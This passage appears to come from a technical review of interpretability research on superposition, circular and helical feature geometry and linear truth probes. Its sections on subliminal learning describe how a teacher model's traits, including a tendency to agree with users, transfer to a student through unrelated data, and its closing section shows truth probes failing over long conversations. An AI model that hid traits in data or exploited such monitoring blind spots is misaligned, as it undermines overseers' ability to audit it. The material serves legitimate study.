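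Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead counted how many latents a sparse autoencoder effectively uses. If latent i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active latents give F = 4, while four latents with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F of about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, its correlation with the true amount of superposition was 0.94.

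| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks | ResNet18 | Several types, including ResNet-18 |
| Image collections | ImageNet | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Measure | Autoencoder error at fixed sparsity | Effective latents per neuron |
| After adversarial training | Falls | Rises for simple tasks with ample capacity, falls for complex tasks or limited capacity |

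The two sets of results conflict less than they first seem to. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ResNet18 is a fairly small network, so limited capacity may explain the fall that Gorton and Lewis found. The results conflict mainly on simple tasks, where Bereska and colleagues found that networks can become more robust while using a larger number of effective features.

Neither measure detects overlaps directly. In Olah's example of four colours and four shapes, a dictionary with one latent for each coloured shape gives F = 16 if all combinations are equally common. With eight neurons, the result is two features per neuron, even though the eight underlying features are perpendicular. An increase in F could therefore mean that the autoencoder has divided features more finely, with no change in how the network stores them.

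### Overlapping output vectors and the transfer of traits

Output vectors are a simpler case because they are known exactly. If uₜ is the output vector of token t, adding α times the vector for "owl" to the final activation changes the score of every other token by α (uₜ · u_owl). The scores of tokens with unrelated meanings can therefore rise together.

Zur and colleagues proposed this kind of link, called token entanglement, in 2025 to explain a finding by Cloud and colleagues. A model prompted to prefer owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists also came to prefer owls. If certain number tokens are linked to "owl", training the second model on them could also increase the probability it assigns to "owl".

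*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates several claims that a "link" between a number and an animal can cover. The number may change the model's preference for the animal in practice, its output vector may overlap the animal's, a fixed readout may find the preference in the activations, or copying an activation from one prompt into another may transfer the preference. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Comparisons between numbers can also mislead if the model splits them into different numbers of tokens. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the effect disappeared when the comparison used only numbers with the same token count.

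A student can learn about "owl" even if that token is left out of training. Suppose the teacher's preference shifts its activation by αu_owl, and five other tokens have output vectors that are perpendicular to each other and each overlap with that of "owl" by 0.3. The teacher's scores for all five tokens rise by 0.3α. If a student has the same output vectors, the smallest activation shift that matches these five increases is 0.3α(u₁ + … + u₅), which also raises its score for "owl" by 5 × 0.3 × 0.3α = 0.45α. If the student matched the scores of all tokens other than "owl" exactly, it would normally recover the full shift, because their tens of thousands of output vectors span the whole space.

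*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) tested this with student models that learned from a teacher's token probabilities. After Madl removed a favoured name from the training loss, the student's probability for it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. Making the name's output vector perpendicular to those it overlapped most nearly eliminated the transfer, while changes of the same size in random directions did not. This is the strongest evidence here that a side effect follows the overlaps, because the experiment changes the overlaps themselves and includes a random control.

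The explanation doesn't extend to every trait. Madl also removed the words that mark agreement and correction from the loss, and a tendency to agree with users still transferred at about 0.63 of its strength in the teacher. Masking neighbouring tokens stopped single-token preferences from transferring, but not this tendency. Its transfer depended mainly on the layers before the output vectors.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using a preference for bears. The student learned from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Removing the names of ten animals from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer but left it above the baseline, so the animal tokens themselves carried much of the preference. Overlaps with other tokens could account for the rest, but this test doesn't isolate them.

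These two experiments give the student the teacher's probabilities, which contain far more information than the lists of numbers used in the original discovery. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect of fine-tuning on such data was noisy and very sensitive to context. The effect appeared when the fine-tuned changes were applied only at the tokens shared by the training and test prompts, and disappeared when they were applied at all the other tokens instead. The overlaps between output vectors are the same at every position, so they can't explain this pattern on their own.

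## Features that one fixed direction does not describe

The experiments so far support the weak claim that language models encode many features as directions. One clear counterexample would disprove the strong claim that they encode all features this way. Researchers have proposed several kinds of counterexample: features that fill a plane or a curve, features that a network encodes by magnitude, and directions whose meaning seems to change during a conversation.

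### A circle for the days of the week

The days of the week can be placed on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at 0 degrees and moving a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, for each day. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Thursday, at 154.3 degrees, is at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding days is a rotation. Adding five days to Thursday rotates it by 257.1 degrees to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, or Tuesday. Passing from Sunday to Monday needs no extra step because a full turn returns to the same point.

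The first coordinate alone does not identify the day, since it is −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Adding a fixed number of days rotates the point, which a matrix multiplication can do. But if the number of days is also a point on a circle, at angle B, the first coordinate of the answer is cos A cos B − sin A sin B, where A is the angle of the starting day. Computing this requires multiplying one activation by another, so the network needs a nonlinear step.

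Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set out when such a feature counts as truly multidimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes does either of two things:

- It splits the feature into two statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place.
- It puts a share of the inputs on a lower-dimensional set, such as a line, separate from the rest. A feature that gives each breed of dog its own axis is an example.

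A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can reduce it. A full circle is irreducible because one coordinate always fixes the size of the other, and no line contains more than a negligible share of its points. Seven exact points on a circle are reducible, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs. Real activations are scattered, so Engels and colleagues apply graded versions of both tests to them.

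They looked for candidates by grouping the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. The sparsity penalty tends to make a dictionary cover a circle with many similar directions, so one group should contain the whole circle. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups each showed a circle, with weekdays, months or years of the twentieth century in order around it. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score from the two tests. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The search found few other interpretable examples, and it is unclear whether the models have few such features or the method missed them.

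Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, even though it has the circles, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day or month to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the plane contains nearly all the information these models use to identify the starting day. The test doesn't establish how the models add days to it.

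### Packing planes instead of lines

A feature that lies on a circle in a fixed plane still fits the additive model if we give it two directions and two linked values. Engels and colleagues therefore keep superposition but describe an activation as a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional features in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Two planes are nearly orthogonal if every unit vector in one has an overlap of at most ε with every unit vector in the other.

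Their proof that exponentially many such subspaces fit starts with nearly orthogonal directions and groups them, which increases the overlaps. If u₁ and u₂ each overlap with v₁ and v₂ by 0.05, the diagonal vectors (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (v₁ + v₂)/√2 have a dot product of 4 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.1. For groups of m directions, the original overlaps must be about m times smaller than ε, which divides the exponent by about m². The one-at-a-time count from earlier then guarantees only 17 planes for ε = 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, although 2,048 exactly perpendicular planes fit.

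Engels and colleagues point out that if their lower bound is close to the truth, models have a strong incentive to give each feature as few dimensions as possible. For planes, however, choosing whole planes at random gives a much better guarantee:

1. Mark 18 directions in each plane, 10 degrees apart. Every line through the origin of the plane is then within 5 degrees of a marked one.
2. If the largest overlap between two planes is s, some marked pair has an overlap of at least s × cos 10°, or 0.985s. Checking the 18 × 18 = 324 marked pairs is therefore enough.
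3. By the union bound, two random planes exceed ε with a probability of at most 324 × 2 exp(−d(0.985ε)²/2). For ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, this is about 1.5 in a million.
4. Each plane already chosen rules out at most that fraction of the others, so we can keep adding planes until there are about 650,000.

That is far fewer than the 390 million single directions guaranteed at the same tolerance, but over 300 times the number of perpendicular planes. Using planes for some features would still leave plenty of room for others.

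### Counting characters along a curve

Unlike weekdays, which are a small set of separate values, a character count can take many values, and nearby values mean nearly the same thing. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it must track how many characters the current line contains.

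A linear probe recovers this count after the model's second layer with an R² of 0.985, but a single "line length" direction does not fully describe how the model represents it. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. Ten latents of a sparse dictionary cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For instance, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Someone who inspected these latents separately could mistake them for ten features instead of pieces of one curve.

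Simpler arrangements have drawbacks. If the counts lay on a straight line, the vector for 150 characters would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for one, and the model would remove much of that difference when it rescales activations. If each of the 150 counts had its own perpendicular direction, they would be easy to distinguish, but 42 would be no closer to 43 than to 140, and the counts would take 150 dimensions.

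A simplified closed loop shows the effect of bending. The counts start evenly spaced around one circle, at 2.4 degrees per character. Adding a second circle that turns twice over the same range, and a third that turns three times, makes the loop bend through six dimensions. All three circles are shrunk so that each vector still has length 1. The table gives the cosine between the vectors for two counts.

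| Characters apart | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Neighbouring counts stay close in both arrangements, but with three circles, the vectors for counts only 20 apart are nearly perpendicular. The distance between neighbouring counts rises from 0.042 to 0.090, compared with 0.007 on a straight line whose longest vector has length 1. Bending therefore makes nearby counts easier to tell apart without making any vector longer.

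As counts get further apart, the cosine falls below zero and then rises again instead of settling at zero. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. They found the same pattern in the model and showed that this form of interference follows from squeezing the desired similarities into a few dimensions.

They also traced how the model uses the curve. The model represents line width on a similar curve, and some attention heads rotate the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. Matching points have a cosine of about 0.25 in the residual stream but nearly 1 after the rotation. These heads therefore respond when the line is almost full. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

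Removing the count's subspace greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Moving the activation to another count's average within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Six dimensions are thus enough to control the behaviour, though this doesn't show that the behaviour depends on a tidy curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model fine-tuned on line breaking had an average error of 4.6 characters, while a model fine-tuned towards an idealized helix had an average error of 7.3. The second model had the larger error even though it matched the helix better over the full range of counts.

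### Adding numbers on several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found related shapes for whole numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the activation for each number from 0 to 99 as a "generalized helix", which combines a line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

When adding 27 and 36, the circle with period 100 gives an approximate answer, and circles with shorter periods make it more precise. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles for 27 and 36 are 97.2 and 129.6 degrees. They add up to 226.8 degrees, the angle for 63. Neighbouring answers are so close together there that a small error could give 62 or 64. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the final digits 7 and 6 have angles of 252 and 216 degrees, which add up to 468 degrees.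 Subtracting a full turn leaves 108 degrees, the angle for 3.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both addends to the last token, a group of neuron layers combines them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation at one number with its helix approximation. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct sum by 7.21. The full activation raised it by 8.34, and nine principal components, the same number of dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, principal components did better than the helix, so the models must also represent numbers in some other way.

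### Do models compute with calendar circles?

Engels and colleagues regard the weekday and month circles as basic units of the models' calendar arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues showed that ordinary linear features form the same circle if they occur together in a seasonal pattern. These positions don't exclude each other, because a shape that comes from word statistics could still be useful for calculation. More pictures of circles can't decide the matter, but several interventions could:

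- Moving an activation between two days should produce a sensible intermediate value if the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity.
- Transferring the intermediate result of a calendar question into another task should reveal whether the model has rotated around a calendar circle or done something else.
- Removing the circle's plane at the point where the model combines its inputs should stop the calculation if the model performs it there.

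*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, first adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied the part of the activation that holds the result from such a question into a plain addition prompt, and the model gave the month question's sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. A rotation around a circle of twelve months would have put both at the same point.

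There is more evidence that the model does not find the answer by rotating the month circle. That circle is present at the month's token. Layer 18 combines the inputs at the last token, but no circle for the answer appears there until layers 22 to 25. Most of the model's mistakes within a single cycle were on questions that pass the end of the year, which a rotation would handle automatically. The circles at layer 18 have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues could steer the calendar answers with directions found on plain addition, although they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. Removing 28 of the layer's neurons, about 0.2% of them, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

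This is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, because changing the month at its own token changes the answer whichever method of addition the model then uses. The calendar circle appears to supply the starting month, and circles for ordinary numbers do the adding. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may work differently.

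In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested points between the days on the ring in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. When they moved an early activation around the ring at a steady speed, the later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they intervened near the output, where few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a step.

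Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the Monday activation towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous measure of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

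Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. Activations moved inwards along the line for one of the days instead of around the ring between them. This resembles seven directions with variable strength, which matters because seven separate points are strictly reducible under the definition above. However, the names of the days are separate tokens, which accounts for part of the step-like response. Days of the week are also an unusually discrete concept, so the result is weak evidence about character counts.

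The calendar circles are therefore weak evidence against the claim that every feature has its own direction. Number circles and the character curve are stronger evidence, because researchers have traced operations that combine or compare positions on them.

### Position encoded by magnitude

All the shapes above lie in a fixed subspace, where linear readouts can find their coordinates. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported a more serious exception in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep updating a single activation vector. They trained the networks to repeat a sequence after reading it. The smallest networks distinguished positions by the magnitude at which they stored each token instead of by direction.

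Suppose a one-dimensional representation stores a sequence of two tokens. Token A has the value 1 and token B has the value −1, and the second token's value is divided by ten before the two are added. The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB then become 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign gives the first token. No single threshold gives the second, because A as the second token produces 1.1 or −0.9, and B produces 0.9 or −1.1. A decoder must subtract the first token's contribution and take the sign of what remains. If all four sequences are equally common, the best linear readout of the second token has an R² of about 0.01.

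The additive model still holds here, since the activation is a sum of two scaled directions, but those directions are parallel, so a dot product can't separate them. Each further position also needs ten times the precision, which limits sequence length. Larger networks in the study used linear representations. The result refutes the strong claim for neural networks in general, but it is not evidence that large language models use magnitude codes.

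### Directions in a long conversation

A feature could also have a direction that works in one context and gives wrong readings in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and fitted a direction that separated factual answers from false ones. They then measured the margin, the reading for the factual answer minus the reading for the false one, summed over questions.

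With no earlier conversation, the direction separated new answers cleanly. After the model was told it was "opposite day" and given two examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative. The direction might have tracked which answer was expected instead of which was true, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples included.

Even the improved direction failed on some questions. The researchers replayed one conversation in which a model comes to claim it is conscious, and another in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for basic science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but a conversation it took part in had a similar effect. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a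 much weaker effect.

The readings can reverse without any feature direction moving. Suppose that truth and "fits the current role" have perpendicular directions, with values of ±1 and ±2. In ordinary conversation the two always agree, so a difference of means points along (1, 2). A true answer reads 1 + 4 = 5 and a false one reads −5, for a margin of 10. When the role requires a false answer, the true answer has the values (1, −2) and reads 1 − 4 = −3, while the false one reads 3, so the margin is −6. Including opposite-day examples reduces this confusion, but other roles may differ from truth in other ways.

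The results therefore don't show whether the model's truth direction changed or the probe never isolated one. Fitting a new direction late in the conversation and comparing it with the original would help distinguish these possibilities, provided the new examples separate truth from role. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a direction fitted on short prompts may be unreliable for monitoring or control in long ones.
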